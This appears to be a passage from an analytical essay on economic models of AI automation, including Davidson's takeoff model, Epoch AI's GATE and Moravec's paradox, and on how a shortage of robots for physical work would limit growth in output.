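His second piece of evidence is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which he uses as a stand-in because graduates are more likely to have jobs they can do from home. He cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most estimates lie between 1 and 3, but lower estimates are more likely to be published, so the true value may be nearer 4.

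Skill and remote work match only loosely, since surgeons have degrees and many call-centre workers don't. A bigger problem is that skilled and unskilled workers are good substitutes partly because either can do the other's physical work, which software can't do. A café that can't find enough experienced baristas can hire a history graduate, who will be making coffee by the end of the week, but a language model can't fill that job.

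For his low case, Barnett uses the elasticity between food and other goods, which economists often estimate at about 0.5. He regards this as a pessimistic lower bound, since people need food to survive.

Jones and Tonetti infer an even lower σ from estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a meta-analysis that favours 0.3 and newer studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. When wages rise, a firm can save labour by relying more on the tasks that machines already do or by buying machines for tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ.

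They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from around 4.3% at its peak in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. The price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown, as one would expect with σ below 1.

This is good evidence that people didn't find endless uses for the computers of that period, but weaker evidence about AI, because those computers did a limited range of tasks. AI that could do all cognitive work would take over new tasks as well as doing old ones more cheaply, and in Jones and Tonetti's own model, taking over new tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines.

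Nobody in this debate has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. The skill estimates are probably too high for this purpose, and the figure of 0.3 is inferred from machines and labour in general. Values from 0.3 to somewhat above 1 all seem defensible for moderate changes, and that range includes both an 18% gain in output and no ceiling on output.

### Why past estimates may not hold for extreme changes

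Even a good estimate of σ might not help much, because economists would base it on how firms respond when one kind of worker becomes somewhat scarcer or more expensive. Barnett's scenarios involve much larger changes, with remote work multiplied by 100 to 1,000 while on-site work rises by about a quarter. The CES function keeps σ constant for mathematical convenience, but nobody has tested whether it stays constant over such a range.

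σ could fall as cognitive work becomes more abundant, because people make the easy substitutions first. A clinic can look at a rash by video and answer questions about medicines by chat. After that it is left with broken arms and blood tests, and more video calls won't help with those. A single average σ would be too high for this last part of the work.

Unautomated physical work limits output less when people have time to adjust. A builder with a half-finished house can't do much with better software. Over ten years, architects could design houses that need far fewer hours on site, and firms could build factories to make the parts. Households can also spend more on games and online lessons and less on restaurant meals. Estimates from a single year would miss most of these changes.

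In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, the economist Benjamin Golub calls the model's fixed ρ a significant limitation because the relationship between people and AI may change. AI that starts out doing routine tasks for experienced staff makes them more valuable, but later versions might supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's broad predictions could change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy.

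Cheap expertise could also make physical workers more productive, but the ceiling formula treats each person's physical output as fixed. If AI advice through a headset let an apprentice fix twice as many boilers a day, and other physical workers improved as much, the ceiling would double with no change in σ. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year.

A model could account for all this by letting σ change with the supply of cognitive work. σ could stay above 1 for the first tenfold increase and then fall below 1 as the easy substitutions run out. Output would first grow quickly, as Barnett expects, and then level off until robots took over more of the physical work.

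## A takeoff model that counts only cognitive tasks

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model forecasts when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. It has no robots and represents physical work only through a stock of machines and equipment. Its best-known result, that AI will take about three years to go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, therefore does not forecast when physical work will be automated. Physical work strongly affects the model's forecast of output, however. If machines and technology stayed as they are, unlimited AI cognitive work would raise world output only about fourfold.

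### How the model gets to three years

The simulation moves forward in steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

where software means the efficiency of the algorithms. The result determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. On Davidson's best guess, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, assuming the algorithms of 2020. He interpolates between these two points to get the thresholds in between, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. So the model has no separate estimate for drafting a contract or for steering a wrench.

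The two points are 4 OOMs apart, and Davidson thinks a FLOP gap of 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible. None of the following evidence comes from robots. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two jumps of that size might take AI from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 2. The gap could also exceed 5 if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months, rather than seconds, to think through.

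Because the three factors in the formula multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson expects the total to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, mainly because he forecasts that the fraction of the world's AI chips used in a single training run will triple every year. That tripling can't last long, and growth then falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The average of about half an OOM a year gives the eight years in his simplest estimate. A more careful treatment of investment raises this to 12 years, still assuming no help from AI.

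AI then starts to speed up its own development. Suppose it can do half the tasks in chip research. Human researchers can concentrate on the other half, doubling the work done on each task as long as AI keeps up with its share. If AI work is unlimited, the gain is eightfold. This is the ceiling from the previous section for workers who can move freely, s^(1/ρ − 1), with s = 0.5 and Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67). Automation raises output in the same way, and this pays for larger training runs. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending on AI research and training then grows faster.

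A short calculation in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy illustrates the size of this feedback. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose progress runs at a speed of 1/x, so it doubles when half the tasks are left. At a constant speed of 1, going from x = 0.8 to zero would take 0.8 units of time. With the feedback it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster. In the full simulation, automation cuts the 12 years to about five, which is almost the same ratio.

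That five-year estimate uses Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth, excluding those that didn't reach full automation by 2100. The median is below five years partly because the gap can't be wide when the requirement for full automation is low, which brings the median gap down to 3.3 OOMs. The median takeoff is also shorter because AI research is easier to automate than other work in some simulations.

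The result varies slightly between versions, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years. It depends more on the training requirement. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years.

### Where the plumber's hands go

Davidson counts a plumber's choice of each movement as cognitive, so an AI that could do all cognitive tasks could control a robot's hand well enough to mend a pipe. The model's definition of full automation therefore includes the software for skilled robots and excludes only the robots themselves.

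The remaining tasks go to capital, which has its own fixed share. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer points out that Davidson is in effect representing robotics bottlenecks by raising capital's share. The reviewer wanted him to make this clear much earlier but considered the problem minor.

Treating physical labor as capital is a bigger problem for anyone using the model to study the physical lag. In the short run, it overstates the lag. If software took over accounting, the accountants could start carrying boxes, as the planners did in the removal firm. But in Davidson's model people can't do tasks assigned to capital, so the accountants' physical labor adds nothing.

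The same treatment could understate the lag in the long run. The model has a single stock of capital, which grows as the economy invests, so a new warehouse relieves the shortage of physical labor as well as a new robot does, even if no robot on the market can yet repair a pipe.

The word "readily" in Davidson's milestone, which allows one year for making the necessary changes, adds an ambiguity. Suppose AI can choose every movement a plumber makes, but suitable robots are five years away. On a strict reading, AI can't readily do that part of the plumber's job, because no firm could put it to work within a year (unless a person wearing a headset carried out its instructions). On a looser reading, AI only needs to be able to choose the movements.

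The three-year figure fits the looser reading. Davidson bases the requirement for full automation on estimates of the compute needed to train AI, and those estimates do not account for the supply of robots. Under the strict reading, he would have to add a condition about robots, and the last few per cent of cognitive tasks could take much longer than his model implies.

### How far unlimited thinking could raise output

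In a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that if cognitive work grew to infinity while physical capital and technology stayed fixed, GDP would rise only about fourfold, no matter how long one waited. His example is a house, which takes physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. The summary for Open Philanthropy puts the limit at about sixfold and calls that figure a "wild guess".

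A simplified version of the model's production function gives numbers of this size. Let K be capital, including the hands, and let C be all cognitive work by people and AI. If both start at 1, output is

Y = (k · K^ρ + (1 − k) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where k is capital's initial share of output. If ρ is negative and C grows without limit while K stays at 1, output approaches the previous section's ceiling for the case where nobody moves, with capital's tasks in place of the tasks people still do:

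Y = k^(1/ρ).

If ρ is −0.5, the limit is fourfold when k is 0.5 and sixfold when k is about 0.41. These values are illustrative, because Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ describes substitution between cognitive tasks, and substitution between thinking and machines could be easier or harder.

The limit depends on how much of a worker's pay the modeller reclassifies as capital. The limits below assume that a third of output goes to machines and buildings and the rest to labour. They use the estimates from the section on physical work, which are 9% and 18% of labour's value for movement alone and 35% for all physical activity.

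| What counts as capital | Capital's share (k) | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.67 | Limit at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings only | 0.33 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 81 |
| Plus movement, at 9% of labour's value | 0.39 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 42 |
| Plus movement, at 18% of labour's value | 0.45 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Plus all physical activity, at 35% | 0.57 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.7 |

At Davidson's elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67, output rises ninefold if workers' physical activity is left out and threefold if all of it is counted. Both of his published figures fall between these values. But here too, a modest change in σ can affect the result more than any choice about how much physical activity to count.

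Output would come close to its limit quite early as cognitive work increased. With k at 0.5 and ρ at −0.5, a hundred times as much cognitive work multiplies output by 3.3, and a thousand times as much by only 3.8. Davidson's best guesses imply that by the time someone trains an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, there will be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies. Cognitive work would then be so plentiful that the supply of machines and physical labor would largely determine output.

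Kording and Marinescu (2025) build their argument in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* on the same contrast, that AI can grow at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour can't. They think economists miss this when they treat AI as just another kind of capital, and forecasters of explosive growth miss it when they apply AI scaling laws to the whole economy. Davidson's model avoids both mistakes in its general treatment of thinking and machines, but it doesn't distinguish machines that can already be mass-produced from robots that haven't been invented yet.

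Davidson sets a much higher limit for research on computer chips. With unlimited AI and no extra equipment, progress there could be about a hundred times faster. In the simplified formula, with ρ at −0.5, that corresponds to a capital share of only a tenth. He explains the difference by imagining that the smartest human minds were copied into computers and billions of them ran at a hundred times normal speed. He thinks they could speed up research enormously, but with technology fixed they couldn't do nearly as much to provide people with goods and services. The forecast of fast chip progress relies on this intuition about laboratories rather than on a measurement.

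### Why a shortage of hands barely changes the three years

In the model, a fourfold limit on output is only a small obstacle to a three-year takeoff, because AI development uses very little of what the limit restricts.

Output affects AI progress mainly by paying for training runs. Davidson sets the cost of the largest run as a fraction of world output, so if output grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, the budget grows four percentage points faster. With capital and technology fixed, AI could at most quadruple the budget by raising output. That is 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a small part of a 4-OOM gap. Most of the compute has to come from better algorithms, better chips and a larger fraction of output, and a shortage of robots for physical work such as plumbing does little to hold those back. The reviewer adds that AI research is close to pure cognitive work, with fewer robotics bottlenecks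 than most other fields.

Physical capital isn't among the seven inputs that Davidson ranks by their effect on takeoff speed. He varied each input from a cautious to an aggressive value and held the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the FLOP gap, and then by the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. The other three inputs concern how easily AI can automate its own research, how much the remaining cognitive tasks slow research down, and how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

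The ranking measures effects on takeoff speed, so physical capital could still be important for output. Capital's share could make almost no difference to the three years and still change the limit on output from ninefold to threefold. The reviewer also criticises the method of changing one input while keeping the others at their best guesses, which can mislead if the input's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer suggests testing pairs of inputs as well.

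The model forecasts sharply accelerating output growth despite the fourfold limit. Ten years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, world output doubles about every 21 years in the median simulation. Five years before, it doubles about every eight years, and one year before, about every eight months.

Two doublings would use up a fourfold limit, so growth like this can continue only if capital or technology grows too. In the simulation, part of each period's output becomes new capital for the next. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* notes that general productivity follows a path set in advance, so most of the further growth has to come from capital. Once cognitive work is unlimited, doubling output without better technology means doubling the stock of machines and buildings, including whatever does the manual work. Davidson himself says the growth rates are very probably too high, because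 the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* also measures takeoff by its economic impact, for instance as the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. These measures include the limit from capital, but Davidson notes that they leave out various possible delays. A shortage of robots could therefore make these estimated times much too short, even if the forecast for AI capabilities were right.

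People who retell the result often leave out the restriction to cognitive tasks. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of "all human jobs" to doing 100%. Davidson's forecast is that AI will be able to make the decisions those jobs involve, whether or not machines exist to carry them out. A reader of the essay could easily conclude that AI will also be laying bricks and changing bandages by the end of the third year.

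### If the hardest tasks are harder than expected

Davidson's model counts controlling a hand as a cognitive task, so physical work would still delay the end of takeoff if AI needed far more training compute to make a plumber's second-by-second decisions than to do office work.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests that Davidson may have underestimated this kind of difference. It describes the FLOP gap as the distance between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for AI, so progress within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence of the gap's size. Differences between fields are more relevant. The easiest and hardest language tasks seem to be more than 4 OOMs apart, and learning by trial and error seems to take at least 4 OOMs more compute than training a language model. The gap could exceed 8 OOMs if these two differences add together and the hardest of these tasks matter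 to the economy.

The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines his evidence. Several of his estimates are lower bounds, and he takes something like their average. If one person says a journey takes at least two hours and another says at least five, the sensible conclusion is at least five, not three and a half. On this view 4 OOMs is too low for a best guess, and takeoff would be slower than the model predicts. (The reviewer nevertheless expected that new algorithms might make it faster and sooner than the model can represent.)

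If controlling hands takes a thousand times more training compute than Davidson assumed, but the first 20% of tasks are no harder, the user has to change two settings in the model. The user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widens the gap between 20% and full automation from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, which keeps the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP.

Making physical work such as plumbing harder for AI in the model also reduces the compute needed to automate the easiest tasks, because the code sets every threshold as a multiple of the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. The threshold for 20% of tasks lies one gap below the requirement for full automation, and the threshold for 5% lies 9.5/7 of a gap below it. Widening the gap therefore lowers the 5% threshold from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP, a factor of about twelve.

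Investors then ramp up their spending about two and a half years earlier, which speeds up everything that follows. With these settings, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. Changing the code to keep the early thresholds roughly where they were lengthens it to 11. In both cases, a harder final stage makes takeoff several years longer than the five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, but the model's standard settings understate the delay.

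Davidson argues for linking the thresholds because tasks that are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark are probably close together below it too. This is reasonable for someone who is unsure how much tasks differ in general, but less so when there is a specific reason for the change, since the difficulty of controlling hands is no evidence of how difficult it is to sort emails.

Davidson finds that a wider gap generally brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and helps with research. That holds when the gap widens because early tasks get easier while the requirement for full automation stays fixed. A physical lag of the kind described here instead widens the gap by raising the requirement for the last tasks, which would normally delay full automation.

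AI may be able to make up for some missing training by thinking for longer. Davidson estimates that this could cut the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and when he includes it, full automation arrives about five years earlier. The reviewer thinks the standard model should include it. But it would probably help less with physical work, because a robot catching a falling patient has one attempt and less than a second to decide, whereas an AI writing a proof can produce a hundred versions and pick the best.

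The reviewer's other main complaint is about delays in deployment. Davidson partly allows for them by using a smaller FLOP gap, reasoning that if firms struggle to hand over just part of a job, AI may become useful for a fifth of tasks only shortly before it can do them all. The reviewer replies that a narrow gap and a long delay may both shorten takeoff on paper but would look completely different in practice, since progress can't keep accelerating towards infinity if every advance takes at least a year to put to use.

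Davidson accepts that the missing delays are a weakness. In his overall estimate, takeoff is about 30% longer than in the simulations, to allow for slow deployment in AI research, the time workers need to change jobs, and the work of gathering data. He also gives more weight to a sudden jump in capabilities, so his median is still three years, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years. He expects slow job changes to matter more for the wider economy than for AI research, because AI might replace truck drivers completely but would probably take over only parts of a researcher's job. None of these adjustments includes time to build the machines that physical work would need.

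## GATE: all tasks on one scale of difficulty

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, ranks every economically useful task, from sorting emails to laying bricks, by how much compute AI needs to do it. The model doesn't include building robots, so AI needs only compute to lay bricks.

### From investment to automated tasks

GATE's planner can increase effective compute by spending on chips or on research into better chips and algorithms. A better algorithm immediately improves every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys new chips. At the default settings, 30% of the chips wear out each year. Research can improve computing per dollar by at most five orders of magnitude and algorithms by at most four.

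The planner then divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, with an allowance for thinking time. AI that thinks for longer can manage some tasks that would otherwise take more training, so at the default settings GATE multiplies the training run by about 300 (2.5 OOMs). Call the result C. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, is then

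f = f₀, if C is below T/10^G;

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + G)/G, if C is between T/10^G and T;

f = 1, if C is above T.

Here f₀ is the share at the start of the simulation, T is the full-automation requirement, G is the FLOP gap in OOMs, and the logarithms are base 10. The function is piecewise log-linear. Plotted against compute in OOMs, it is flat, then rises at a constant slope, then is flat again.

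By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and T is 10^36.5 FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5×10^25 FLOP (about 10^25.7), which is 10.8 OOMs below T. Users set the gap as a fraction of those 10.8 OOMs, and the default of 55% gives 5.9 OOMs. New automation therefore begins when C reaches about 10^30.6, and each further OOM automates another 15% of all tasks.

The table shows what these defaults imply. Its last column gives the minimum compute one AI worker needs for a year of work on the hardest task automated so far.

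| Share of tasks AI can do | C needed (FLOP) | Training run needed (FLOP) | Least compute per AI worker (FLOP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start of new automation) | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 10^15.9 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 | 10^19.5 |
| 90% | 10^35.8 | 10^33.3 | 10^23.1 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 | 10^24.0 |

Epoch AI admits that its evidence for the 55% is weak. It reasoned that a decade of growth on current trends would increase training compute by about five orders of magnitude, and that other researchers expected AI to be able to automate much more by then. Those forecasts include Davidson's, which covers only cognitive tasks, and a study of exposure to language models, so they provide little evidence about how much compute it would take to automate bricklaying.

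The sources also differ on where the gap begins. The documentation and an appendix to *GATE* measure it from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, but the paper's automation function starts from the initial share, which is 10% by default. If the 5.9 OOMs run from 20% to 100%, the line is slightly flatter and new automation begins at about 10^29.8 FLOP instead of 10^30.6. The end point stays the same, so the difference matters little for physical tasks if they are among the hardest.

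### From automated tasks to output

Running AI supplies what Epoch AI calls digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute the planner assigns to it divided by the compute one worker needs. A worker needs nine orders of magnitude more compute for the hardest task than for the easiest. Epoch AI based the bottom of this range on early character-recognition software and the top on an estimate of the human brain's computation, plus a margin because brains are very efficient.

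An H100 chip performs about 3×10^22 operations a year. With 2025 algorithms, one digital worker on the hardest task would need about 30 chips, while a single chip could run about a thousand workers on a task halfway up the scale. When AI can only just do a task, it has to think for much longer, and each worker can need up to 100,000 times the minimum compute in the table. This extra requirement disappears as training runs grow.

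GATE adds the digital workers on each task to any people who do it. If x is the total number of workers on a task, the labour composite is

L = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ),

with ρ always below 0. The default of −0.65 means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch AI took roughly the midpoint of the values of ρ implied by the capital–labour range of 0.45 to 0.87 in the background section.

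Output is then

Y = A · L^(1 − α − μ) · K^α · F^μ,

where A is productivity, which stays constant, K is ordinary capital and F is a fixed factor such as land. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so the fixed factor has no effect unless a user turns it on.

As a result, AI labour can raise output much more in GATE than in Davidson's model, where unlimited cognitive work with the same machines and technology raises output about fourfold. In GATE, once AI can do every task, a hundred times as much labour raises output twentyfold with no extra machines, and more labour would raise it further. Digital workers in GATE do physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, so extra chips can relieve a shortage of either kind of labour.

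### Physical work without robots

If bricklaying is near the hard end of the scale, the model represents a digital bricklayer as a few dozen chips, without a robot body. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* that the model assumes "disembodied AIs can perfectly substitute human labor across all tasks", when in practice they would probably need equipment such as robots. The documentation also says that the model leaves out bottlenecks in robotics.

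Treating some of the ordinary capital as robots wouldn't fix the problem, because in GATE the planner can automate bricklaying without investing in any capital. Also, as in Davidson's model, all ordinary capital is alike, so an office block counts for as much as a robot.

*GATE* notes that digital workers may have a different production function in the physical world. For example, the same chip can prepare tax returns and check contracts, but a robot that welds car doors can't also bathe patients, and someone has to build and repair it.

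Golub makes a related point in his review for Epoch AI. In GATE, growth is fast because AI turns labour into something investment can accumulate. Golub objects that algorithms, software and specialised capital accumulate, but the labour itself doesn't, because firms switch copies of an AI on and off as they need them. The distinction is mostly verbal for software, but it matters a great deal for physical work, because the specialised capital would include robots, and GATE has no stock of them.

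*GATE* also leaves out data. AI capability in the model depends only on compute and algorithms, which Epoch AI concedes could make its timelines too optimistic. Epoch AI expects data to be especially expensive for tasks that involve acting in the real world or running physical experiments. If a robot has to learn to change a dressing by practising, faster chips won't shorten each attempt. Firms may also need thousands of robots to collect the data, in which case a shortage of robots would delay the software as well as the physical work.

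### Settings that can stand in for a physical lag

Users can still approximate a lag, mostly by changing settings that Epoch AI designed for something else.

Raising T to make the last tasks require more compute also delays the automation of earlier tasks. If a user raises T by three OOMs, to 10^39.5, the start of automation rises from 10^30.6 to 10^31.9, because the gap is a fraction of the distance to T. AI then automates sorting emails later, as well as laying bricks. The user can bring the start back to 10^30.6 by raising the gap fraction from 55% to about 65%, which is within the allowed range. But the halfway point still moves from 10^33.2 to 10^34.5, because raising the end of a straight line also raises the points in the middle. *GATE* notes that any other function could replace the line, so a modeller could move only the physical tasks up the scale by changing the code.

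Either way, the planner can shorten the lag by buying more chips. That makes sense if the lag exists because robots lack the intelligence to handle a trowel, but more chips won't help if factories can't make enough robots.

Users can also raise the compute needed to run a digital worker on the hardest task by up to a factor of 100. This makes the hardest work expensive, as the price of a robot would. But this added cost falls as fast as the price of effective compute, and there's no reason to expect motors and gears to get cheaper at the same rate.

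Another option is to stop AI from ever doing some of the tasks. The model has an add-on for investors' beliefs about how much AI will be able to automate. In Epoch AI's documentation, the highest share that investors consider possible is also the share that AI eventually reaches, so setting it to 0.8 leaves a fifth of tasks to people for good. (The paper describes a stricter version, in which at least one of the possibilities must be full automation.)

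Suppose the 35% of working hours that McKinsey classes as physical were 35% of GATE's tasks, and AI could never do them. At the default ρ, the ceiling formula from the section on output implies that output could rise about elevenfold from the start of the simulation, when people do 90% of tasks. This assumes that displaced workers move freely into the remaining tasks and that capital grows in proportion. The setting is useful for studying how much an economy could do without robots. It represents a lag poorly, though, because the physical tasks are never automated, and the planner knows this from the first year and invests accordingly.

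The same add-on can instead represent investors who are unsure whether capable robots will ever exist. In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can automate all of them. They invest cautiously at first, then revise their beliefs when AI passes each limit. Investors in GATE learn about these limits from larger training runs, whereas real investors would learn about them from watching robots at work.

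Turning off labour reallocation makes physical work scarcer, because an accountant who loses her job can't retrain as an electrician. In the same example, the ceiling falls from elevenfold to about fourfold. Yet *GATE* reports that this choice usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth. The likely reason is that a shortage of electricians doesn't last long if AI can soon do their work. The choice could matter much more if robotics were substantially delayed.

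A lower ρ also tightens the bottleneck. Users can choose values from −0.2 to −5, and at −5 the elevenfold ceiling drops to about threefold, even if displaced workers move freely. But ρ applies to every pair of tasks, so a user who makes spreadsheets a poor substitute for plumbing also makes them a poor substitute for reports. Very low values can also make the calculation unstable, according to the paper.

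The fixed factor can represent a physical resource that investment can't increase, such as land. It doesn't fit robots, because factories can make more of them. If μ is at its maximum of 0.3, ten times as much labour and capital raises output only fivefold. The fixed factor slows growth but doesn't put a ceiling on output, because in this formula a large enough increase in labour can make up for any shortage of it.

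Capital adjustment costs come closest to the time it takes to build things. To add I to a capital stock of K in one year, the planner has to spend

I + a · I²/(2K),

where a is one year by default and two at most. Doubling the stock in a year therefore costs 1.5 times the normal price by default, and twice the normal price at the slowest setting. Epoch AI makes these costs sound heavier than they are. Its documentation says that if the planner spends an amount equal to the whole stock in one year, about 70% of the money is lost, but its own formula implies that about 73% gets through and 27% is lost.

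The stock of chips is much harder to expand quickly. With the default settings, doubling it in a year costs ten times the normal price, because Epoch AI wanted to reflect how long it takes to expand the chip supply chain. GATE would represent the lag far better than any existing setting allows if it had a separate stock of robots with similar costs and required robots for physical tasks. Raising the cost of ordinary capital slows down warehouses as well as robots, and it still lets AI do tasks like bricklaying without a body.

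In Epoch AI's experience, the most important parameters are T, the gap fraction and the returns to research on hardware and software, all of which concern compute. A user who wants physical work to affect GATE's forecast will therefore probably change it most by moving the whole automation line, although this is a poor way to represent a shortage of robots.

### Fast growth and what drives it

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reports that automation in the model raises growth over roughly a decade to between 2 and 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%. Even with modest returns to research, within two decades the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks.

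Growth in GATE speeds up most when automation is nearly complete, partly because the automation function is a straight line. Each OOM of compute automates about the same number of tasks, but those tasks make up a growing fraction of what people still do. An OOM that cuts the human share of tasks from 90% to 75% raises the ceiling on output by a factor of 1.6, while one that cuts it from 30% to 15% raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Both figures assume that workers can move freely and that there is enough capital. If the last tasks are mostly physical, the fastest growth in GATE comes from automating the work that AI is least likely to be able to do without new machines.

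Growth could be very fast even before then. An elevenfold increase over ten years, with people still doing all the physical tasks, would mean growth of about 27% a year. If displaced workers couldn't switch tasks, the fourfold increase would still mean about 16% a year. So on GATE's default assumptions, a lag in robotics would cut the boom short rather than prevent it.

However, the elevenfold figure depends on people producing eleven times as many buildings and machines, and they would still be doing construction by hand. If the capital stock didn't grow at all, output would rise less than fivefold.

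In *AI and explosive growth redux*, a follow-up on GATE's results, Epoch AI says it expected the model to produce explosive growth but was surprised by how quickly and reliably it did so. It concludes that Baumol effects, the drag from tasks that are slow to improve, are "overrated". That conclusion follows fairly naturally from a model in which more compute eventually removes every slow task, but the result is much weaker evidence about an economy in which some of those tasks can't be automated until there are robots to do them.

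The default scenario also has the planner devoting 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion, to AI development in the first year, a result that Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the world invested about $200 billion in AI computing in 2024. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights another startling result from the same scenario, 23% growth in world GDP in 2027.

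The planner spends so much because it knows that every task will become automatable and that chips alone will then supply all the world's labour. If many of those digital workers also needed robot bodies, a dollar spent on chips today would buy less work later, and the planner would have less reason to invest early. Just before giving the 20% figure, the announcement of *GATE* lists the model's omission of robots as one of the limitations behind such predictions.

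Epoch AI also advises against treating these results as precise quantitative predictions. The optimiser can go wrong for some combinations of settings, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after the release, describes GATE as having more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method. According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE is also likely to predict poorly near full automation and after it. This seriously limits its use for studying the physical lag, since physical tasks may well be the last to be automated.

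Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, admires the model and recommends publishing it. He particularly likes that it takes bottlenecks seriously, which he finds rare in what technology leaders say about AI. Besides the fixed ρ, he criticises the fixed list of tasks, because AI may create work as well as take it over. He gives the example of medical trials. A thousand new drugs developed by AI would need a great many volunteers with real bodies, but in GATE the share of tasks left to people can only shrink.

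## Moravec's paradox as a higher compute requirement

GATE and Davidson's model both measure a task's difficulty by the compute AI needs to do it. A modeller who wants physical tasks to be automated last therefore needs a reason to think they take more compute than office work. The usual reason is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make a computer do calculus than to make it pick up a cup.

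### Moravec's own argument

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the results were a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs did worse than a six-month-old baby would have, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing completely.

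Moravec also estimated that the average computer of around 1990 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He attributed the difference to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills are so common that nobody admires them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

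Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had already argued that AI was short of computing power. He calculated that the human visual system does 10,000 simple operations a second on million-pixel images. His laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture. He compared AI to flight, where builders can get a crude machine off the ground with a strong engine and then improve it. *GATE* cites this essay as an inspiration for its link between compute and automation.

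Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembers McCarthy joking that the field had enough computers and needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Anyone who models the paradox as a compute threshold is siding with Moravec.

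Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described something very close to GATE's scale. He compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the peaks. Growing computer power slowly floods this landscape, and he expected the water to reach the peaks within another half century. Since the peaks include social interaction, the hardest tasks in his account are not all physical.

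### Erdil's version

In his essay on the paradox, Erdil starts by comparing the amount of information in the brain and the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes therefore can't set the strengths of the connections. The genome has room only for the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each child has to learn the rest.

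It follows that the natural comparison with training an AI is one person's upbringing, not the whole of evolution. Erdil puts the brain's computation at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second. A person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds before the age of 30, so lifetime learning takes

10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP to 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 FLOP.

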